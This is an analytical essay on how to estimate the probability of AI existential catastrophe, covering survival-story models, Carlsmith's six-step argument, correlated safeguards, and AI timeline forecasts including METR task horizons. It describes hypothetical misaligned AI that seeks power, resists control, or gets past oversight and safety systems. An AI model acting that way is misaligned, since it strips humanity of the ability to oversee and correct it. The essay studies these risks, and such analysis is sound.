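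It is also evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of a forecast about extinction. A superforecaster who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does, would forecast a 0.4% chance of extinction. If recent progress convinced her that superintelligence was certain to arrive by then, her forecast would rise only to 1%. To reach 3%, she would have to change her mind about whether people can control it, which mathematics benchmarks don't test.

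The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's forecasters were and how much they worried about long-term risks. More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer would test their views on AI timelines better than a benchmark does, but it would still be weak evidence about whether such an AI would be dangerous.

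Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has earned much trust on this question, and the wide spread of estimates supports them. When one group says 20% and another says 0.12%, at least one of them must be badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the spread alone. If some engineers put a bridge's chance of collapsing at 1 in 5 and others at 1 in 800, you would conclude that they didn't understand the bridge, and you probably wouldn't drive across it.

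Ruth also can't ignore the worried group just because its members can't prove their case. If she thought there was a 4.4% chance that 20% was the right estimate, and otherwise accepted 0.12%, her own estimate would be 1%. Someone who refuses to give any probability doesn't have to accept that calculation, but can't use the disagreement as a reason to think the risk is below 1%, because that would be giving a probability too.

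## Turning several uncertain steps into one probability

Ruth got her 1% by averaging over rival models of how AI might go. She could instead split the question into steps. Most people have little sense of how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they may have views on whether researchers will get stuck, or whether governments would agree on a ban. If Ruth puts a probability on each step, she can multiply the probabilities. She is still guessing, but Karl can now see which guess he disagrees with.

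*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an encouraging example from California, where environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies argued for decades about what to do with old offshore oil platforms. Once they had a model that set out the assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organizations agreed on the same plan, and the state made it law. Their problem was easier to examine than AI risk, though, because the platforms already existed and could be inspected.

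### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a simple argument. AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. People survive if either claim is false, and the three philosophers see four main ways for that to happen:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
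- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would lead to such AI.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful AI systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Most estimates of AI risk start with the assumption that humanity carries on, then consider what could go wrong. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out in a commentary that the method described here instead starts with the assumption that powerful AI will destroy us, then considers what could save us.

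Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's position to tossing up to four biased coins. If the coin for a technical plateau lands heads, everyone survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the coin for a cultural plateau, and so on. Doom requires four tails:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

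The word "given" means that the last number is the chance that oversight would fail specifically in a world where scientists succeeded, nobody enforced a ban, and powerful AI turned out to have the wrong goals.

If all four coins are fair, P(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues work through examples of imaginary people with other views. The middle columns give the probability each person assigns to each survival story if the earlier ones have failed.

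| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements about individual safeguards compound when their failure probabilities are multiplied. The pessimist thinks each of the four safeguards is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so his P(doom) is 9⁴, or 6,561, times hers. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, but her chance of survival is only about three times his. They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working, and they put his P(doom) between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should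 be 32%.

"AI Survival Stories" estimates that P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, is at least 5%, because each story of how humanity might survive has serious problems. The obstacles that skeptics point to might delay powerful AI for decades, but probably not for millennia. A ban would have to last just as long, and every country would be tempted to cheat. If powerful AI systems are built, they may compete with people for resources or resist attempts to control them. Oversight would need to be almost perfect, because small risks add up over time and people tend to respond to safety gains by building more powerful systems.

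Suppose you think there's an 80% chance that a plateau of either kind will save us. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep P(doom) below 5%, you have to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. Ruth's 1% would require 95% confidence. But she would also get about 1% by giving each of the four stories a 68% chance, which sounds much more moderate.

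Her estimate isn't directly comparable to that of Cappelen and colleagues, which covers a few thousand years. If a 6.25% risk were spread evenly over 3,000 years, each century would carry a risk of about 0.2%. But if powerful AI appears this century and most of the danger comes soon after, nearly all of the 6.25% could fall within this century.

They also use a different definition of doom. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out a future where AIs hold political power but let people run their private lives. If that arrangement were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition Ruth and Karl use, so her estimate has to cover more than theirs.

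### Do the safeguards depend on one another?

Safety researchers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when a hazard gets through a hole in every slice. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out that this picture works best when the slices are independent. During the Covid pandemic, for example, closing the borders did not affect whether people washed their hands.

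Grossi thinks alignment and oversight are more closely connected. The best way to control powerful AI will probably be to use other AI. If alignment fails, people can't trust that other AI, so they lose their best form of oversight too.

He therefore divides oversight into a kind that relies on aligned AI and a kind that doesn't. Since he has no reason to favor either, he gives each of them half of oversight's 50%. If alignment fails, only the kind that doesn't need aligned AI is left, and it has a 25% chance of working. Oversight then fails 75% of the time:

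0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi adds that a ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight. Oversight can then be of three kinds, relying on aligned AI, on a ban, or on neither. When oversight is the last safeguard left, alignment and the ban have both failed, so only a third of its original 50% chance of success remains. Oversight now has a five in six chance of failing, which raises P(doom) to 10.4%.

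Grossi describes the rise from 6.25% to 9.375% as roughly a 33% increase, but it's a 50% increase. More seriously, his assumptions contradict each other. He assumes that if alignment works, AI-based oversight is certain to work too. Since alignment has a 50% chance, AI-based oversight must have at least a 50% chance. But he also gives it half of oversight's 50%, or 25%.

He could drop one of the assumptions, but the answer depends heavily on which one:

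- He could keep oversight's overall chance at 50%. AI-based oversight then uses up all of it, nothing is left for worlds where alignment fails, and P(doom) is 12.5%.
- He could keep the assumption that half of successful oversight is AI-based. Oversight as a whole would then have to be certain to work, and P(doom) would be zero.

He could also assume that oversight without aligned AI has a 25% chance. That gives 9.375% again without any contradiction, but the 25% would be a guess that ignorance alone wouldn't justify.

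The original formula already allows for the connection that worries Grossi, because it uses the probability that oversight fails given that alignment has failed. Someone who thinks carefully about that situation and still says 50% doesn't need to correct their estimate. Grossi's warning applies to people who write down 50% because they have no idea, without noticing that in that situation they have already lost their best safeguards.

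Safeguards can also affect each other through what people do. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads to an attempted ban and research loses its funding. A powerful AI appears anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. He thinks something similar happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the research that would have produced safer reactors. In his scenario, the AI might also learn that people tried to prevent it from existing and conclude that they're a threat.

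Cappelen and colleagues describe a case in which preventing one disaster leads to a worse one. In 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. They suggest that people who are counting on a ban should prepare to use accidents politically, though they don't suggest causing any.

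### Ways to survive that nobody has listed

Humanity might also survive in some way that isn't on the list. Cappelen and colleagues mention that they could add an option for "other survival stories", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Grossi gives it a 50% chance of saving humanity if the four named stories fail, which lowers P(doom) from 6.25% to 3.125%. He then supposes that the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance. That makes eight stories in total, and P(doom) falls to 0.39%.

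It's hard to improve on an estimate of 50%, because nobody knows what the catch-all contains. Grossi points out that people have often failed to foresee how a new technology would be used. People first developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories initially declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for it in the telephone business. He concludes that we probably can't give P(doom) a number or even a range, only a probability that depends on what we assume about the catch-all.

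But equal weights cause trouble even without a catch-all. Each row of this table treats every way to survive as a fair coin.

| Ways to survive | Number of coins | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives somehow | 1 | 50% |
| AI never gets powerful enough, or it does and spares us | 2 | 25% |
| The four survival stories | 4 | 6.25% |
| The four stories and a catch-all | 5 | 3.125% |
| The four stories and four more | 8 | 0.39% |

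The rows of the table reflect the same knowledge about AI and differ only in how finely the possibilities are divided. Giving each story 50% favors whichever side has the longer list, so it isn't a neutral way to express ignorance. The 6.25% is useful only if 50% is a considered judgment about each of these four stories. If 50% means "no idea", 25% is just as good an answer as 6.25%.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a catch-all doesn't help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. His example of a neglected scenario is a world with many superhuman AIs, possibly none of them on our side, where the others keep each one from taking over. He thinks a similar reason may explain why no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far. One person can't do it alone, and it's hard to organize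 a large group of people who want to kill or subjugate everyone else.

Dung points out that if you estimate P(doom) by listing ways to survive, you will probably miss some, and your estimate will be too high. If you instead add up the probabilities of the ways AI could destroy humanity, the same problem will probably make your estimate too low. He suggests doing both and treating the answers as an upper and a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong.

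Cappelen and colleagues have published replies to Dung and four other critics, though not to Grossi. They accept that, in principle, their method gives an upper limit. But they compare it to working out whether a friend will come to your party. You might consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and you know enough about parties to think other reasons for staying away are unlikely. They think their four stories likewise cover most of the plausible ways to survive. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody has similar experience of civilizations surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

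They would add Dung's world of many AIs as a fifth story, but they aren't sure it would be safer than a world with one. If some of the AIs are aligned and others aren't, the aligned ones might bargain with the rest and secure a share of the world's resources for people. But the AIs might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might be stronger because making an AI safe makes it less capable.

The upper limit also depends on getting the named stories right. If Ruth gives alignment a 50% chance when it really has a 10% chance, her P(doom) could be too low even if she has missed several ways to survive. The other critics mostly argue about individual stories:

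- Rory Svarc argues that AIs could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, just as countries do. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because they are similarly powerful, and people wouldn't be a match for a superintelligence. They add that they don't have to prove that alignment will fail, only that it might.
- Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred think that anger over lost jobs could lead to a ban on more capable AI. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because such anger has usually only delayed new machines. Their one exception is a New Jersey law that still stops drivers from pumping their own gas. Angry workers in America would also have little influence on China.
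- Vredenburgh worries that people could survive but be miserable for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues admit that their definition leaves this out. They think it is unlikely, because an AI that took so many of our resources would have the same reason to take the rest.

### Does adding steps make the number too small?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 5% estimate came up earlier, split the question differently. In 2021 he listed six claims that would all have to be true for misaligned, power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each claim a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

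| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to make such AI aligned than to make misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful, high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
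| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%. Modest increases in several probabilities can double their product. Changing his first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would have raised the total to just over 10%. He considered his numbers rough, and his low-end and high-end estimates ranged from 0.1% to 40%.

Some people think this method makes almost any claim look unlikely, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages that Trump would need to get through and given him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, but this doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. However, a candidate who has survived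 three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so Trump's chance at the fourth should have been higher than 50%.

People may make this mistake with AI by forgetting to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. They may also avoid numbers like 95% because such numbers sound overconfident. If the right figure for each of six steps is 90%, the product is 53%. Someone who cautiously writes 70% for each will get 12%, and will probably feel that she has been fair to both sides. Catastrophe might also happen without one of the steps. For example, a laboratory could build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to do so.

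Carlsmith replied that people who refuse to split up a claim can easily overlook how many things it requires. He had also tried setting out the argument in fewer steps, and in terms of what would have to go right as well as what would have to go wrong. He accepted that some dangerous futures don't fit his six steps, but doubted they made up more than about half of the risk. A commenter added that good forecasters often split questions up this way. The commenter thought that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that looking at each step corrects for this.

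Splitting up a question can also make the answer too big. If a forecaster lists six separate routes to catastrophe, gives each a 10% chance, and treats them as independent, the chance of avoiding all six is 53%, so her P(doom) is 47%. Her method assumes that we must avoid every route to survive, whereas Carlsmith's assumes that every step on his list must happen for there to be a catastrophe. It helps to try both, and to write down an overall guess before doing any multiplication. If the answers are far apart, at least one of the inputs needs rechecking.

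### Why the average and the median differ

In 2022 a health economist argued in an essay contest entry that the community's estimates of AI risk were much too high. He surveyed 42 people, recruited from blogs and forums where AI risk is a common topic, about a version of Carlsmith's steps. His questions assumed that someone would invent AGI but did not specify by when. For each of the six questions, he picked one person's answer at random, and he multiplied the six answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times.

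Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. His best single estimate was 1.6%, although the ordinary average of his results was about 9.65%. He got the 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies odds together instead of adding probabilities, so results close to zero lower it a lot.

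He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we haven't found any aliens. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none, because the chance of that is one half.

Low results are common because one low answer sharply reduces the product, and no high answer can make up for it. If five people say 60% and the sixth says 1%, the product is below 0.1%. If the sixth says 100% instead, the product is still only about 8%.

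It's easier to see what is going on with two steps. Suppose powerful AI already exists, and catastrophe requires both alignment and oversight to fail. Ruth isn't sure how likely either failure is. In each case, she thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two are independent, there are four equally likely possibilities:

| Chance that alignment fails | Chance that oversight fails | Chance of catastrophe |
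|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The median, or middle value, is 0.09, and the mean, or ordinary average, is 0.25. Ruth would also have got 0.25 if she had ignored her uncertainty and used 0.5 for both steps, so her uncertainty lowers the median without changing the mean. The mean stays the same because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. With four steps like these, the median falls to 0.008, but the mean is 0.0625, the same as the probability that four fair coins all land heads.

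The economist was therefore right that most of the worlds in his simulation are fairly safe, but this doesn't make the overall probability low. The few very dangerous worlds raise the mean, just as one pessimistic model accounts for half of Ruth's 0.96%.

Ruth needs the mean to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. Suppose an electrician called Smith wired one in ten of the houses in a town, and did it so badly that each has a 50% chance of catching fire this year. The other houses each have a 1% chance. The median risk is 1%, but an insurer who doesn't know which houses Smith wired should expect 5.9% of all the houses to catch fire, and would soon go bankrupt if he set his prices using the median.

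The economist used a similar story about Smith to make a different point, that a homeowner should find out who wired her house rather than just insure against the average risk. If Smith did it, she would want to replace the wiring immediately, and otherwise she could stop worrying. For AI, he thought it would be most useful to find out whether people could contain a misaligned AI that had begun to gain power, because the answer best separated his safe worlds from his dangerous ones. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts were much more pessimistic about containment than the others, though the two groups mostly agreed about the rest.

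His 1.6% is also sensitive to extreme answers. When he left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, at a commenter's request, it rose to about 7%.

### When the steps move together

The mean stays the same only if the steps are independent. Suppose Ruth decides that whatever makes alignment likely to fail would make oversight likely to fail too. Then either both probabilities are 0.1 or both are 0.9. The chance of catastrophe is 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean is 0.41 instead of 0.25. If one probability were high whenever the other was low, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.09 either way.

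The general rule for two uncertain probabilities X and Y is:

mean of (X × Y) = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance measures how much the two move together. In Ruth's example it is +0.16 when they rise and fall together, −0.16 when they move in opposite directions, and zero when they're independent.

This matters for the economist's result because he mixed answers from different people. Someone who was pessimistic about one step was often pessimistic about others, and shuffling the answers removes that correlation. When he multiplied each person's own answers together, the mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% after shuffling, though the figures aren't perfectly comparable because some people skipped questions. He thought the correlations were too weak to overturn his main point, and the median is well below the mean with either method. But decisions should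 be based on the mean, which is nearly twice as high without shuffling.

It isn't obvious whether the answers should stay together. If pessimists are just gloomy people, their gloom isn't evidence about AI, and shuffling the answers might remove some of the bias. But the steps could share real causes. If AI improves very quickly, researchers have less time to work on alignment, governments have less time to agree on a ban, and overseers face a more capable opponent. If AI arrives early, that could have some of the same effects. On the other hand, in Cappelen and colleagues' story about the city, good oversight makes a ban less likely, so those two safeguards are less likely to fail together.

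Ruth doesn't have to calculate a covariance if she estimates the chance that oversight fails given that alignment has failed. Suppose she thinks the two move together. Alignment failing is then evidence that she is in the bad world, where both failure probabilities are 0.9. The chance that she is in that world rises from 50% to 90%, so the chance that oversight fails too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Multiplying 50% by 82% gives the right answer, 41%. If she had used 50% for oversight as well, she would have made the same mistake as someone who gives Trump a 50% chance at every stage.

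The effect is larger with all four survival stories. Suppose Ruth gives Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist and their pessimist a 50% chance each of being right. P(doom) is 0.01% if the optimist is right and 65.6% if the pessimist is right, so hers should be the average, 32.8%. She would get only 6.25% if she took her average chance of failure for each safeguard, 50%, and multiplied it across all four. For her P(doom) to be 1%, she would have to give the pessimist only about a 1.5% chance of being right.

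## How timelines and alignment difficulty combine

The date when superintelligence arrives could affect how dangerous it is, so Ruth shouldn't estimate a single risk for all dates. She can divide the century into periods and ask two things about each one: how likely superintelligence is to arrive then, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. She multiplies the two answers for each period and adds up the results:

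P(catastrophe) = sum over all periods of P(arrival in that period) × P(catastrophe, given arrival in that period)

Superintelligence can first arrive only once, so the arrival probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Any probability left over is the chance that it doesn't arrive this century, which adds nothing to the total risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe counts towards the period in which superintelligence arrived, even if the catastrophe itself comes later.

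The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula:

| Arrival | Probability of arrival | Probability of catastrophe, given arrival then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2030–2050 | 40% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 2050–2100 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.4% |

Suppose the skeptics who think language models are a dead end persuade Ruth that superintelligence is much further away. She cuts her three arrival probabilities to 1%, 10% and 30%, which leaves a 59% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Her total is now 0.1% + 0.3% + 0.3%, or 0.7%. Her probability of arrival by 2030 has fallen to a twentieth of what it was, but her total has fallen only to about a fifth.

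Karl then persuades her that superintelligence would also be a hundred times safer than she thought, whenever it arrived. This brings her total down to 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. In this example, doubt about early arrival isn't enough to make the risk negligible. If Ruth kept her original conditional risks, the lowest of which is 1%, she would have to be at least 99.3% sure that nobody will build superintelligence before 2100 to reach 0.007%. That is a much stronger claim than doubting that anyone will build it by 2030.

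The example also assumes that a later superintelligence would be safer. If the conditional risks instead rose over time, from 1% to 3% to 10%, Ruth's estimate would again be 3.4% with her original arrival probabilities. With the skeptical ones it would be 3.3%, so expecting a later arrival would barely reduce it.

### Would a later superintelligence be safer?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) is an early attempt to model how timelines and alignment difficulty combine. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose a figure between the 90% or more that he thinks the risk could have been without any alignment research and Ord's estimate of 10% for this century, which assumes that people will put a lot of effort into safety.

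McAleese then guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Progress could slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, or speed up as more people join the field and researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the ones they are worried about. He supposes these effects roughly balance, so he has the risk fall at a constant rate.

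Ruth can put McAleese's line into her formula by reading off the risk near the middle of each period, which is 44% in 2028, 32% in 2040 and close to zero in 2075. Her original arrival probabilities then give a total of about 22%, and the skeptical ones give about 3.7%. Timing matters more here than in her own table because the risk falls steeply. But someone who accepts McAleese's line and the skeptics' timelines still gets a higher number than Ruth started with.

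Extra years could help in other ways, such as giving governments time to train inspectors and negotiate agreements. But some years might improve safety more than others. If AI made no progress for twenty years, alignment researchers would spend those years studying systems that might have little in common with the eventual superintelligence. By McAleese's own reasoning, an extra year shortly before superintelligence arrives would probably help more than an earlier one.

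Waiting could also make AI more dangerous. If nobody has built superintelligence by the time a few rich companies can afford to, more organizations will be able to try as computer chips keep getting cheaper. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang. Small teams may not be able to pay for safety researchers, and inspectors may not know these teams exist. Agreeing to slow down would also be harder with more competitors. In the worst case he considers, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

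If superintelligence arrives late, the number of people able to build it will depend on what caused the delay. If chips are the obstacle, only large organizations will be able to build it when it first becomes possible. If the obstacle is a missing idea, as many skeptics think, chips will keep improving until somebody has the idea, and then many people may be able to use it. So those skeptics have a reason to expect superintelligence to arrive late, but also a reason to worry more about it when it does.

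Humanity also faces other dangers in the meantime, some of which an aligned superintelligence could prevent. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which accumulate as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, and step risks, which come from a single event such as inventing a new technology. On the estimates he uses, state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003% a year. That is about 300 times smaller than the one-percentage-point reduction in risk he expects from each year of alignment research, so a long delay would clearly be worth it if these were the only other dangers.

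New technologies are a bigger problem. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other future inventions at about 8% this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08% a year, much less than the one point a year by which alignment research is assumed to lower the risk from AI. But that rate of progress may not last. In Ruth's original table, moving the arrival of superintelligence from 2040 to 2075 lowers its risk by only two points, while 35 more years of new technologies would add nearly three.

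Ruth's total covers only AI, so those other catastrophes don't belong in it. They could affect it indirectly, though, because governments at war or short of resources would find it harder to cooperate on AI safety.

McAleese admits that his numbers are very uncertain, but he thinks being right to within a factor of ten is good enough because existential risks differ so much in size. That is accurate enough to compare AI with asteroids, but not with other new technologies, where his figures are 10% and 8%. The second comparison determines how long a delay would be worthwhile.

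### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Most forecasters predict the arrival of AGI, which may come before superintelligence, and they define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Sarma and colleagues' RAND review (April 2026) collects other people's forecasts, including those on Metaculus, but doesn't endorse any date.

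| Forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all useful tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
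| Metaculus, early 2026 | AI that meets the platform's fixed criteria | Median about 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They give that an 80% chance, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel was predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is first built.

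Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. By late July 2026, the site listed October 2032, and August 2028 for a weaker kind of general AI. Metaculus must settle its questions using criteria anyone can check, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. The median in the survey of AI researchers also moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047 in a year.

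A forecaster can also expect AGI soon and its effects much later. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The earliest of these dates may be the important one for Ruth's formula, because an AI could be dangerous before its developer sells it.

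The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November, all the group's forecasters thought a stronger milestone would probably arrive in 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

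The main reason for the latest change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of this by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

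Outsiders cannot easily check this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

Ruth can't copy their forecast straight into her table, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose she accepts a 50% chance of such AI before 2028 if nobody slows it down, but thinks there's a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date. Her probability of arrival before 2028 is then 30%.

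People who run AI companies also now expect AGI sooner. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was five to ten years away, and that by October 2026 he thought it was two to three years away. He acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Both have a financial interest in AI, but they had the same interest a year earlier, so it doesn't explain why their forecasts changed.

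Recent experience also favors people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. This is a reason to make the panel's dates earlier, but nobody can tell by how much, because an obstacle could still slow progress later.

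This very large disagreement about timing changes Ruth's total by a factor of about four if she keeps her original conditional risks of 10%, 3% and 1%. The panel's answers might lead her to give the three periods probabilities of 5%, 35% and 40%, for a total of about 2%. The 5% is her own guess because the panel's published answers don't include 2030. If she leaned towards AI Futures and chose 70%, 20% and 5%, her total would be about 7.7%. Lifland and colleagues would also reject her conditional risks, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that could replace all their researchers.

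### Why task lengths settle only part of the dispute

Many forecasts of short AI timelines rely on a trend METR has measured in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR gives AI systems tasks that people have also done and measures difficulty by how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

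The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capabilities, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

The trend has already surprised the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the best 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

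Someone who wants to turn the trend into a date has to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it counts as superintelligent, or at least as able to replace human researchers. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. This table starts from 16 hours in March and assumes that the doubling continues:

| Target | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
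|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | Summer 2029 | Early 2032 |

These dates fall within about five years of one another, a much narrower range than the one Ruth started with. But they depend on the trend continuing and on one of these targets being the right one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying mainly on time horizons because they don't know what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether to expect the doubling to get faster, and the answer can change the date a great deal.

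METR's tasks may also be easier for AI than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines what AI companies have published about their own use of AI and finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI completes real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours.

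Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If that explained a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap would remain, which is about two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that the length of real tasks AI can handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than in forecasts based on the METR trend. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the dates in the table will be too early.

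*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its tests in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

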